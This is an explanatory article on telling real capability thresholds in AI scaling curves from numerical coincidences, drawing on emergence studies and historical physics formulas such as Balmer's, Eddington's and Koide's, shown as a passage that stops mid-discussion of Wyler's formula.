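# How to tell a real threshold in AI scaling from a numerical coincidence

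## What a claimed capability threshold is and how it is measured

In AI research, a threshold claim is a claim that an ability or behaviour changes sharply at a particular value of something developers set or measure, such as a model's size, the amount of training, its prediction error, or a ratio between two such quantities. The best-known example comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which examined three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication in two series of language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. The models got almost nothing right over several orders of magnitude of training, and then accuracy began to rise. This happened at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs, the elementary calculations that make up training) and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for GPT-3, and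 at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters for LaMDA.

The models did these sums "few-shot", meaning that the prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new problem, with no further training on the task. OpenAI had published arithmetic results two years earlier in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using 2,000 random problems for each type of sum. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 80.2% of three-digit additions. Memorization explains little of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other type of sum less than 10% of the time. Yet Wei and colleagues list 13 billion as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge. They mark the size at which the score rises above roughly zero, even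 though the model still gets more than nine in ten of these problems wrong.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that one cannot predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models, but this does not follow. A child who cannot reach a door handle at two will reach it at four, and one could predict the month fairly well from a growth chart. Much of the later argument about emergence comes from confusing the claim that an ability is present only in larger models with the claim that it was unpredictable. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later collected more than a hundred reported cases that fit the first half of the definition.

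### How a scaling curve is made

The evidence for a claimed capability threshold is nearly always a scaling curve, a plot of performance against scale. The plotted models come from a family, meaning models of different sizes that share a design, a body of training data and a training recipe. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In some families, the amount of training data also varies. Google trained its 8.6-billion-parameter LaMDA on 132 billion tokens and its 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on 674 billion, so a curve drawn through LaMDA mixes the effect of size with the effect of data.

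Researchers give every model the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and apply a scoring rule that turns the answers into a number. For arithmetic, the usual rule is exact match, under which 37 earns no credit when the correct answer is 38. Some critics argue that rules like this create the appearance of a sudden jump in ability.

The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in scale takes up the same width. Developers tend to make each model several times larger than the last, and on a linear axis all but the largest would crowd against the left edge. But a logarithmic axis also makes a steady gain per additional FLOP bend sharply upwards. Wei answered this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* by redrawing the arithmetic plot on a linear axis, where the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters is harder to read but still there.

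The plot cannot show what happens between its points, and the gaps are large. The table gives some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues report, with the ratio of training computation calculated from their figures. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses.

| Test and model family | Last size near chance | First size clearly above | Increase in training computation |
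|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Arithmetic, LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |
| MMLU, Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

A "threshold" for MMLU in Chinchilla could therefore lie anywhere in a 66-fold range, or be a gentle slope across the whole of it.

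### Loss and perplexity

Scale measures what goes into a model, and loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, which is the one thing pretraining (the long first stage of training, on raw text) teaches it to do. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use invented probabilities, suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.125 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.25 after "I really like". The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithms here are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39 after the sign change, so the loss is 1.39.

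Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have dropped to 1.16 and the perplexity to 3.2. Because each number can be calculated from the other, people often use the two names interchangeably, as OpenAI's chief scientist does in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

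A loss figure is meaningful only in relation to the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) used to compute it. Predictable text gives a lower loss than unusual text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses this point to argue against comparing figures across companies, since two laboratories can both report a loss of 0.9 without having equally good models.

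Researchers can also compute loss on the correct answer to a test question, which can reveal improvement while a model is still getting the question wrong. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) includes a small example in which GPT-3 models of increasing size name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models assign almost no probability to the right names. Larger ones recognise that the answer should be a president but favour George Washington for both, and only still larger ones get both right. Loss on the correct answer improves smoothly with size in these experiments, even though the outputs appear to improve in distinct stages.

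### What changes, and along which axis

In the arithmetic result, performance jumps at a particular number of parameters or amount of training computation. A threshold found in one model family is a poor guide to another. By the figures of Wei and colleagues, the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA took as much computation to train as the 13-billion GPT-3, about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but still scored near zero. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the 175-billion GPT-3 and the 137-billion LaMDA did not. Better data or differences in design may explain this, but nobody ran the expensive experiments that would separate the two. Wei and colleagues themselves do not claim that an ability requires a fixed scale.

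A threshold can also be claimed at a critical value of loss rather than scale. The reasoning is that loss already reflects the quality of the data and the training recipe, so two models with equal loss should have similar abilities whatever their sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes pretraining loss as a more fundamental predictor of abilities than parameter count. In the most prominent recent example, Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics. In 2022, Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, and the curves looked much like those plotted against computation. They looked alike because perplexity fell closely in step as computation rose in the two model families used, so these data cannot show whether perplexity or computation matters.

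A critical ratio is a different sort of claim because it concerns the balance between two quantities and can hold at any size. The usual ratio is training tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with nearly the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, or 1.2 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 19 per parameter. The claim that training works best near a certain ratio describes an optimum, and performance often changes little near an optimum. The claim that behaviour changes abruptly once the ratio passes some value is much stronger, and evidence for an optimum doesn't support it.

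Researchers also report sudden changes within one training run, as the number of tokens a single model has seen increases. Kendiukhov describes the standard case, a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, in-context learning (using earlier text in a prompt to predict later text) reduced the models' loss by less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. Afterwards it reduced the loss by about 0.4 nats, at all sizes. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. This is better evidence than most scaling curves offer, because a developer can save a model hundreds of times during training but can train only a handful of sizes, and because researchers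 can examine the mechanism. A plot of final performance against model size need not show a jump, however, because all of these models changed at about the same number of tokens, and any model trained well past that number, large or small, will have the circuit.

### What "sharp" can mean

In the strictest sense, a sharp change is a discontinuity, in which a quantity jumps from one value to another without taking the values in between. When water boils at constant pressure, its density jumps from that of a liquid to that of a vapour, with no uniform state in between. Physicists use "phase transition" for changes that become discontinuous, or singular in some other way, as a system grows without limit. Wei and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any dramatic change that people would not have foreseen from studying smaller systems.

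No scaling curve made so far could establish that accuracy jumps discontinuously as model size increases. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took 13.6 times as much computation to train as the 13-billion-parameter model, and it scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, while the smaller model scored under 10%. These two measurements are consistent with a sudden jump at, say, 60 billion parameters, but also with a steady rise of about six percentage points for every 25% increase in computation.

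More often, "sharp" means steep but continuous, with most of the rise taking place within a narrow range of scale. The claim should state how wide that range is, for instance "from 10% to 90% within a threefold increase in computation". Testing it requires several models inside the range. Models far below the range show that scores stay low across a wide span of scale, which is compatible with either a steep or a slow rise later.

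"Sharp" can also mean that nobody predicted the change. Wei uses this sense to answer the objection that a model with 1,000,001 parameters will hardly outperform one with 1,000,000. He grants that accuracy might look smooth if one could test models at small enough steps in size, but holds that the important fact is still that performance is flat up to some size and that extending the flat part does not predict the rise. By his account, developers can predict some of GPT-4's losses from models with a thousandth of the computation, but cannot predict other behaviours even from models with half. His strongest cases are tasks on which performance gets worse over several sizes before rising steeply.

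That position is fair, but it changes what counts as evidence. Whether a rise was predictable depends on the forecasting method as much as on the model, and extending a flat line is about the weakest method there is. Wei allows that a smoother measure might predict better and calls the question open. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked of OpenAI's loss chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even if he is right, every one of those capabilities could have improved gradually over years. Conversely, boiling is a real discontinuity, yet it is easy to predict. A steep rise in capability also becomes predictable once somebody has seen it happen in a similar model family. Someone who sets out to show a jump therefore has to decide before collecting data whether to test for steepness, which can be done with closely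 spaced models, or for surprise, which requires a forecast written down beforehand.

### Danger levels, and the cost of being wrong

AI companies also use "capability threshold" in a different sense. In safety frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, it means a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. People choose where to set this level, so a model may reach it through smooth improvement, and may also improve suddenly at a harmless skill without coming near it.

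Both meanings of "threshold" matter when developers choose where to set limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal from Pachocki that laboratories adopt common limits, set partly by loss, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Such a limit can be useful even if abilities improve smoothly across it. But if a laboratory chooses a value because a coincidence led it to believe that abilities jump there, it will hold back where nothing special happens and may relax where it should not. A forecaster who trusts a false threshold will likewise be wrong to expect little progress before it and a surge just after.

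The opposite error, missing a real threshold, is also easy to make, as the Word in Context test shows. When given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test at any size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same general architecture and about eight times the computation of the largest GPT-3. If a dangerous ability appeared the same way, a developer would test one model, find nothing, and train the next at ten times the scale without having prepared a test for the ability it gained. Wei and colleagues warn that risks could emerge just as abilities do. Requiring stronger proof of every threshold reduces the number of false ones accepted but increases the number of real ones missed, so the right standard depends on how the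 answer will be used.

### Null models, p-values and Bayes factors

Evaluating a threshold claim requires a null model, which is an explicit description of how the data would look if there were no threshold. The simplest null model in this field is random guessing. Suppose an AI model answers 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 2.1% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model is true. It is not the probability that the AI model was guessing, which also depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand and how well other explanations fit the result.

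The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. A model with a true accuracy of 75% on such questions has a 20.2% chance of scoring exactly 15, compared with 1.5% for a coin, so the Bayes factor is about 14 in favour of the 75% hypothesis. But the data favour the coin over a model with 95% accuracy by a factor of more than six, because a model that accurate would rarely miss five. The factor therefore depends on which hypotheses are compared. The updated odds also depend on the initial odds, which are multiplied by the factor. If the odds were 49 to 1 against the 75% hypothesis, a factor of 14 raises its probability from 2% to only about 22%.

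The null hypothesis for a threshold is a smooth rise in scores across the whole model family, with no break. Guessing is the right null hypothesis for testing whether a model has an ability at all, but beating it is not evidence of a jump, because a model halfway up a gentle slope beats it too. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on 2,000 additions, with a standard error of 0.9 points, which rules out guessing beyond reasonable doubt. The same experiment is weak evidence against a smooth rise, because six of the eight models score at or near the floor and only two remain to show the slope.

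## What became of numerical coincidences in physics

A claim that behaviour changes at a particular loss, size or ratio starts with a number someone noticed in data, often before anyone could explain why it should matter. Physicists and chemists have been noticing such numbers for more than two centuries. Experimenters have since measured some of the quantities involved millions of times more precisely, so we can see which claims held up and ask what might have distinguished them from the others at the start.

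### Balmer's hydrogen lines

Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, known as spectral lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, took Anders Ångström's measurements of four of these lines and looked for a common factor. Balmer's paper, translated in *Johann Jacob Balmer (1825-1898)*, gives the result: the wavelengths are 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The fractions look arbitrary until one writes the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32. Every numerator is then a square, and every denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

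wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5, 6

In the worst case, the formula missed Ångström's measurement by one part in 40,000.

The formula's fit to four hydrogen lines was not yet strong evidence, because a patient person can find some pattern in four numbers. Setting m to 7 gives a fifth line at 3969.65 ångströms, which Balmer did not know of. He supposed that either hydrogen emitted it only under other conditions or his formula did not hold generally. A colleague, Professor Hagenbach, then told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured that line and several beyond it, partly in the light of white stars. The formula matched five new lines to within about one part in 1,400. That is much worse than the fit to the first four, but observers at the time disagreed by nearly one part in 1,000 even about the first line. Balmer also listed wavelengths for lines he had no measurements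 of, and worked out that the lines must get closer together as they approach 3645.6 ångströms, a limit they never pass.

ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula* describes a second paper in which Balmer applied his formula to all 12 lines then known. Many of the measured wavelengths matched the formula to within 0.1 ångström, but at least one was off by about 4 ångströms, which Balmer attributed to measurement error. He was presumably right, since the formula has held up.

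Nobody could say why Balmer's formula worked. Physicists expected atoms to vibrate somewhat like musical instruments, with simple harmonic ratios, and according to a biography from the University of St Andrews, they were bewildered as to what could produce Balmer's lines. They used the formula anyway. Johannes Rydberg and others modelled more general formulas on it, and Balmer himself had suggested replacing the 4, which is 2², with other squares. This would give lines no one had seen, but physicists later found them. Balmer died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library, and the mechanism came in 1913 from Niels Bohr. An electron in an atom can occupy only certain orbits, which the whole numbers in the formula label, and light comes from jumps between them. The statistician I. J. Good, in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, points out that Bohr did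 not predict the formula but devised his rule for orbits to explain it after a colleague showed it to him.

### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout proposed that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and inferred that all elements consist of hydrogen. The evidence was weak, and better measurements contradicted him. Chlorine, for instance, has an atomic weight of about 35.45, and its difference from a whole number is not a measurement error.

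Yet the weights do cluster near whole numbers. Good took a table of 49 atomic weights as chemists knew them in 1960 and counted 27 within 0.1 of an integer. If the weights were unrelated to integers, we would expect a fifth of them, or 9.8, to fall that close. Scattering 49 numbers at random would produce 27 or more such cases about once in 16 million tries. Part of the good fit, however, comes from using a better unit than Prout's. The table set oxygen at exactly 16, which makes hydrogen 1.008, while Prout's unit was the weight of hydrogen, which makes oxygen 15.87.

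The explanation took about a century. An atom's weight comes almost entirely from its protons and neutrons, which weigh nearly the same, so a single kind of atom has a weight close to a whole number. The weight is not exactly whole because protons and neutrons differ in mass by about 0.14% and binding them together releases energy, which reduces the mass. Chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, or isotopes, with weights near 35 and 37, and chemists were measuring the average.

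Prout's exact rule was false, but the approximate version reflected something important about atoms. Good complains that statisticians tend to test only the exact version of a rule, reject it, and lose the useful idea too. Researchers could make the same mistake with a threshold claim. If someone claims that an ability appears at a loss of 2.20 and a careful test rules out 2.20, there may still be a real change nearby.

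### Eddington's 136 and 137

The fine-structure constant, written α, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force between charged particles and light. It is a pure number, the same in any system of units, and its inverse is close to 137. Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, tells how Arthur Eddington, one of the leading astronomers of his time, set out in 1929 to derive it from theory alone. He obtained

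1/α = 16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136

Eddington's theory first gave 136 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant. This did not agree with experiment, but at first he did not believe his theory was wrong. As experiments kept giving about 137, he found a reason to add one, based on the indistinguishability of particles of the same kind. He insisted on exactly 137 for the rest of his life.

For some years the new value fit the measurements. The Swedish publication Kosmos (1936) calculated 136.9 from the best constants of the day, and the errors it quotes for those constants combine to about 0.4. Better measurements had brought the accepted value to 137.0360 by 1969, with an uncertainty of 0.0002. *The number 137.035*, a web page that tracks the constant's history, gives the 2022 figure as 137.035999177, with an uncertainty of 21 in the last two digits. Eddington's integer is now wrong by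 more than a million standard errors. Eddington also could not have known that the strength of the force depends on the energy at which it is measured. NIST's *The fine-structure constant and quantum Hall effect* gives an inverse of about 128 at the energy corresponding to the mass of the W boson, and concludes that 1/137 is not an especially fundamental number.

The success of Eddington's other derivations should have worried his contemporaries most. He calculated the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's from a quadratic equation and got 1847.6. The version in his last book contains an extra factor built from 137/136, which brings the answer to 1836.34, much nearer the measured 1836.15. He also derived the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, as 528 kilometres per second per megaparsec. This agreed with the observations of the time, and Kragh reports that Eddington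 took the agreement as support for his method. But those observations were wrong by a factor of about seven, and the modern value is near 70. When a derivation from pure theory reproduces a mistaken measurement, its author almost certainly used the measurement somewhere, knowingly or not.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius found a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun in 1766, and Johann Bode published it six years later. In astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), it is

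distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars, and so on. For Mercury one has to set n to minus infinity, which removes the second term. By the distances in *On Bode's law*, the rule fitted all six known planets to within about 5%, provided one left an empty place at 2.8 between Mars and Jupiter. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, where the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the first asteroid, at 2.77. After two successes like these, many astronomers reasonably took the rule seriously. Then came Neptune, at 30.1 instead of 38.8, and Pluto, at about half the distance the rule requires.

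Statisticians have since asked whether the Titius-Bode rule's successes need explaining. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) reviews their attempts. In 1969 Good compared the rule with a null model in which planets lie at random on a logarithmic scale. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, penalised the rule by a factor of 5 for the omissions, and still got a Bayes factor of 300 to 700 in its favour. In 1971 Bradley Efron used a different null model, in which each gap between neighbouring planets is larger than the one before, and the factor fell to 1.6. In 1988 Conway and Zelenka repeated Efron's analysis, leaving out only Pluto, and got about 1, which favours neither the rule nor the null model. Nearly all of the drop came from the change of null model.

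Hayes and Tremaine objected that Efron's null model had no physical basis, so they built one that did. They placed nine planets at random on a logarithmic scale and discarded any system whose planets were too close together to stay in stable orbits, until they had 4,096 systems for each of several definitions of "too close". Without that condition, our Solar System fitted a Titius–Bode formula three to six times better than the average random system. Under the stricter conditions, it fitted about as well as the average. This is because, if each planet keeps a zone clear in proportion to its distance from the star, tightly packed planets will form a geometric progression, and the Titius–Bode rule is close to one.

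Hayes and Tremaine then allowed every random system the same exceptions that astronomers had historically allowed our own: one gap and up to three ignored planets. The Solar System now fitted 10 to 30 times better than the average. They attributed this to the exceptions, which people had chosen because they suited the Solar System. Dropping a model size from a scaling plot because it doesn't fit is a similar choice.

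Astronomers also tested the rule on planets around other stars. In 2013 Bovaird and Lineweaver predicted 141 undiscovered planets using a looser version of the rule, in which the orbital periods in each system form a geometric progression with its own ratio. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for 97 of these planets in data from the Kepler space telescope, which detects planets as they pass in front of their stars. They found five. They also found an unpredicted planet in a system that had fitted the rule well until then.

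Kepler would have missed most of the 97 predicted planets even if they existed, so finding only five is weaker evidence against the rule than it sounds. Many would never cross the face of their star as seen from Earth, and others would be too small to detect. After allowing for this, Huang and Bakos expected about 15 detections, or 10 under a different assumption about how common small planets are. If detections are independent, the chance of five or fewer is about 0.3% when 15 are expected and about 7% when 10 are expected. The search therefore counts against the rule, but how strongly depends on how common small planets are, which astronomers did not know well.

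The rule still has supporters. Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, made 228 further predictions and picked out the 77 that would be easiest to see, of which they expected observers to detect about 15%. Such predictions are hard to refute, because most of the planets would go undetected even if they existed. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the planets in the real ones influence each other's positions. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) also favours the rule after a comparison with random systems, but acknowledges that stable systems fit it better than purely random ones and that it may still lack an accepted explanation.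 None of this conflicts with Hayes and Tremaine, since planets that must keep clear of one another will be more evenly spaced than planets placed at random. That weaker regularity does seem to have some predictive use. Turtelboom, Dietrich and colleagues (2024), in *Searching for Additional Planets in TESS Multi-Planet Systems*, checked predictions for 52 systems and found that those based on the typical ratios between neighbouring periods in Kepler's systems agreed best with the planets discovered since 2020.

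### Dirac's large numbers

The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 2 × 10³⁹ times stronger than the gravitational attraction between them. The age of the universe is around 10⁴⁰ when measured in units of the time light takes to travel the classical radius of an electron. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac proposed that two such enormous numbers could not be close by accident. If they are linked, the ratio of the forces must increase as the universe ages, so gravity must be getting weaker.

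According to Kragh, Dirac predicted that the strength of gravity should fall each year by three times the Hubble constant, or about two parts in ten billion at the constant's modern value. In 1948 Edward Teller argued that stronger gravity in the past would conflict with the fossil record, though George Gamow later showed that the argument depended on the assumed age of the Solar System. Astronomers have since tracked the Moon's distance for decades by bouncing laser pulses off reflectors on its surface. Their measurements show that any change in gravity must be smaller than about one part in a trillion a year, some 200 times less than Dirac's rate.

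The match has also become looser. Astronomers in the 1930s put the age of the universe at about 2 billion years, which is 7 × 10³⁹ of Dirac's units and within a factor of three of the force ratio. The modern age of 13.8 billion years is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ units, or twenty times the force ratio, which is still surprisingly close for numbers of this size.

In 1961 Robert Dicke offered an explanation that does not require gravity to change. Living observers need carbon and other heavy elements, which form inside stars, so they cannot exist until some stars have completed their lives. Nor can they easily exist once most stars have burned out. They will therefore find that the universe is about as old as the lifetime of a star. That lifetime depends on how weak gravity is, and in atomic units it is roughly the same huge number as the force ratio. A universe a thousand times older would not show the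 match, but it would also have no observers. On this account, the match is real and arises from when observers can exist to make the comparison.

### Koide's formula

The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, which have the same charge but much larger masses. In 1981 Yoshio Koide proposed that the three masses obey

(mₑ + m_μ + m_τ) / (√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

The left-hand side would be 1/3 if all three masses were equal and would approach 1 if one were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is in the middle of the possible range. Physicists knew the electron and muon masses very precisely, and from these the formula gives a tau mass of 1,776.97 MeV (a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass). The measured value at the time was about 1,784 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 3. The prediction was too low by a little over two standard errors, and a strict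 referee might have rejected the formula for that reason.

Experiments in the 1990s lowered the tau's measured mass to about 1,777 MeV, and the current value is 1,776.93, with an uncertainty of 0.09. To judge roughly how strong this evidence is, suppose the old data made any mass between 1,775 and 1,790 MeV equally likely. The chance of the mass falling within 0.1 MeV of Koide's figure would then have been about 1 in 75. This is good evidence from a single prediction, but it would not by itself overcome strong initial doubt.

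There are two reasons for this doubt. Koide obtained the formula from a model in which electrons and quarks consist of smaller particles called preons. Experiments have ruled out the values this model gave for the quark masses and for the angles that govern how quarks change type. The second reason is that particle masses, like the fine-structure constant, depend on the energy at which one defines them. Theorists expect a simple relation to hold at very high energies and only approximately at low ones, but Koide's holds for the low-energy masses. In 2009 Yukinari Sumino proposed a new symmetry that would cancel the expected deviation, but nobody has observed it.

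Attempts to extend the formula have had mixed results. The three heaviest quarks give about 0.669, which is close to 2/3, but the three lightest give about 0.57. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six quarks, so one close match means little. After more than forty years the formula still fits, and there is no accepted explanation why.

### What separated the cases

All six formulas fitted reasonably well when they appeared or after one correction, so the initial fit did little to distinguish real laws from coincidences. Knowing whether a formula came with a theory didn't help much either. Eddington had the most elaborate theory of all, Koide's theory was wrong even though his formula has survived, and Balmer had no theory.

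New predictions were a better test, but they have to be precise. The Titius–Bode rule predicted Uranus's distance from the Sun to within 2%, but any roughly even spacing would have put the next planet beyond Saturn in that region. People would have noticed if Balmer's formula had been off by even one part in 1,000. The formula also faced many more tests, because each further spectral line had to fit with nothing left to adjust. The Titius–Bode rule failed its third real test when it got Neptune's distance wrong.

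The trend in accuracy is perhaps the most useful guide, because checking it requires only better measurements. An exact relation must keep fitting as the error bars shrink, while a coincidence need not. The discrepancy in Koide's formula fell from 7 MeV to 0.04 MeV. Eddington's 137 fitted only while the uncertainty was large enough to hide the 0.036 difference, and better data also ruled out Lenz's formula of 6π⁵ for the proton-to-electron mass ratio. Good includes this test among eight questions to ask of any numerical match, along with how simple the formula is and whether it belongs to a set of similar formulas that also hold. For a threshold in AI, the equivalent is to train more models close to the claimed value and see whether the estimate settles there or moves away.

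Related formulas deserve more caution than Good's list might suggest. The other hydrogen series strongly supported Balmer's formula because it predicted them before anyone had seen the lines. Eddington also had a family of successes, but these should have counted against him because he knew the answers beforehand and could adjust his reasoning until it reached them.

The mechanisms that settled these questions had consequences that people could check separately. Isotopes explained why chlorine broke Prout's rule, and chemists can separate and weigh them. A mechanism can also explain a match while undermining the claim built on it, as Dicke's did with the claim that gravity is weakening and orbital stability did with the claim about planetary spacing. Anyone proposing a threshold should therefore look for dull causes of the pattern as well as exciting ones.

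None of this justifies ignoring a match just because nobody can explain it. A physicist who did so in 1885 would have been wrong about Balmer's formula for 28 years, and a chemist would have been wrong about Prout's hypothesis for longer. Good credits this kind of number-matching with a part in the origins of quantum mechanics, the theory of gravitation and quantitative chemistry. But two or three successes in six cases don't indicate the usual success rate, because these cases are famous and most failures are not. *The number 137.035* lists more than a dozen amateur attempts at the fine-structure constant alone, and few physicists could name one of them. Balmer's approach is reasonable to copy. He published the wavelengths his formula predicted for lines he had no data on, and wrote that only observation could show whether the formula held that far.

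## Estimating how easily a number can be matched by chance

Better measurements took decades to separate the good physical formulas from the bad. Someone judging a new match can't wait that long, but can estimate how often chance would produce one as close. One way is to count the formulas a person might have tried. Another, which Good used, is to weigh a formula's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers have applied both methods to the proton-to-electron mass ratio.

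### Counting the formulas

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence note in the *Physical Review* pointing out that 6π⁵ comes to 1836.12. The best measurement of the proton-to-electron mass ratio at the time was also 1836.12, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Lenz gave no reason why the two should match. In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) asked how surprising the match was.

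They allowed 14 constants: the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant (0.577), the golden ratio (1.618) and its reciprocal. They also allowed seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms. Each formula combines two constants with one operation, then combines the result with a third constant. Lenz's formula, π⁵ × 6, has this form. The 14³ choices of constants and 7² choices of operations give 134,456 formulas.

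When a computer evaluated all the formulas, every number from 1.0 to 9.9 matched at least one, as did about 86% of the three-digit numbers from 10.0 to 99.9. Only 1.2% of five-digit numbers, such as 1836.1, had a match. Many formulas duplicate one another and most give small values, so only about 2,000 results fall between 1,000 and 10,000, where there are 90,000 five-digit numbers to match.

Amir and colleagues conclude that Lenz's match should surprise us at least mildly. Even 1.2% is probably too low for this number, because it averages over the whole range. About 35% of their results begin with the digit 1, so the chance for a number between 1,000 and 2,000 is more like 3 or 4%. It also matters how many constants people had tried. At 1.2% each, someone who checks 58 unrelated five-digit constants has an even chance of finding at least one match.

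The bigger difficulty is deciding which formulas to count. When Amir and colleagues added constants named after various mathematicians, coverage of five-digit numbers rose from 1.2% to 42%. No list is obviously the right one, and they drew up theirs 65 years after Lenz published his formula. The result for short numbers depends much less on this choice. If a claimed AI threshold is known to only two digits, say a loss of 2.2, some short formula will always match it, so finding one isn't evidence of anything.

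*Numerical search for a fundamental theory* (Vanchurin, 2007) used neighbouring numbers as a control. It took the Weinberg angle, which relates electromagnetism to the weak nuclear force, to be 0.48290 radians with an uncertainty of 0.00005. The formula 2/(1 + π) falls inside that interval. A program then searched for the simplest formula in each of 300 nearby intervals of the same width, and only 1.7% had one as simple. Allowing square roots as well raised this to 4.7%. A second constant was unremarkable without square roots, but when they were allowed, only 2% of nearby intervals had a formula as simple as its own.

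Vanchurin did not claim that either formula was true, and said that deciding would take better measurements. The angle's value also depends on its definition. Under the definition in NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants*, it is now about 0.492, some 30 standard errors from the formula's value.

None of this makes sense for a number that depends on human units. There are exactly 10! seconds (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) in 42 days, but only because of how people chose to divide the day. In *On the Calculation of the Fine-Structure Constant*, Gross recalls that a journal published a spoof of Eddington in which three physicists "derived" absolute zero, −273 °C, from 2 × 137 − 1. An AI model's loss also depends on a human choice, because it changes with the tokenizer.

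### A match with a derivation

A perfectly black object radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The units of the quantities involved determine the constant of proportionality, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, except for a pure number of about 40.80262, which agrees with 2π⁵/15 to seven figures.

2π⁵/15 looks like a worse formula than Lenz's. Writing it with the constants Amir and colleagues allow takes five constants and four operations. There are more than a billion formulas of that length and only nine million seven-digit numbers, so counting formulas would give no reason to take the match seriously.

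But 2π⁵/15 follows from Max Planck's theory of radiation, in which each frequency contributes in proportion to x³/(eˣ − 1), where x is the frequency divided by a quantity proportional to temperature. Adding up these contributions gives π⁴/15. The remaining 2π comes from light's two polarisations and the range of directions in which it leaves the surface. Experimenters can check the theory separately by measuring how much light the object emits at each frequency. NIST now lists the Stefan–Boltzmann constant as exact because physicists calculate it from constants with values fixed by definition.

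Having a derivation is not enough if nobody else can follow it. In August 1971 Physics Today's *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* reported on a formula by Armand Wyler, who had obtained it from the volumes of certain symmetry groups:

α = (9 / 8π⁴) × (π⁵ / (2⁴ × 5!))^(1/4)

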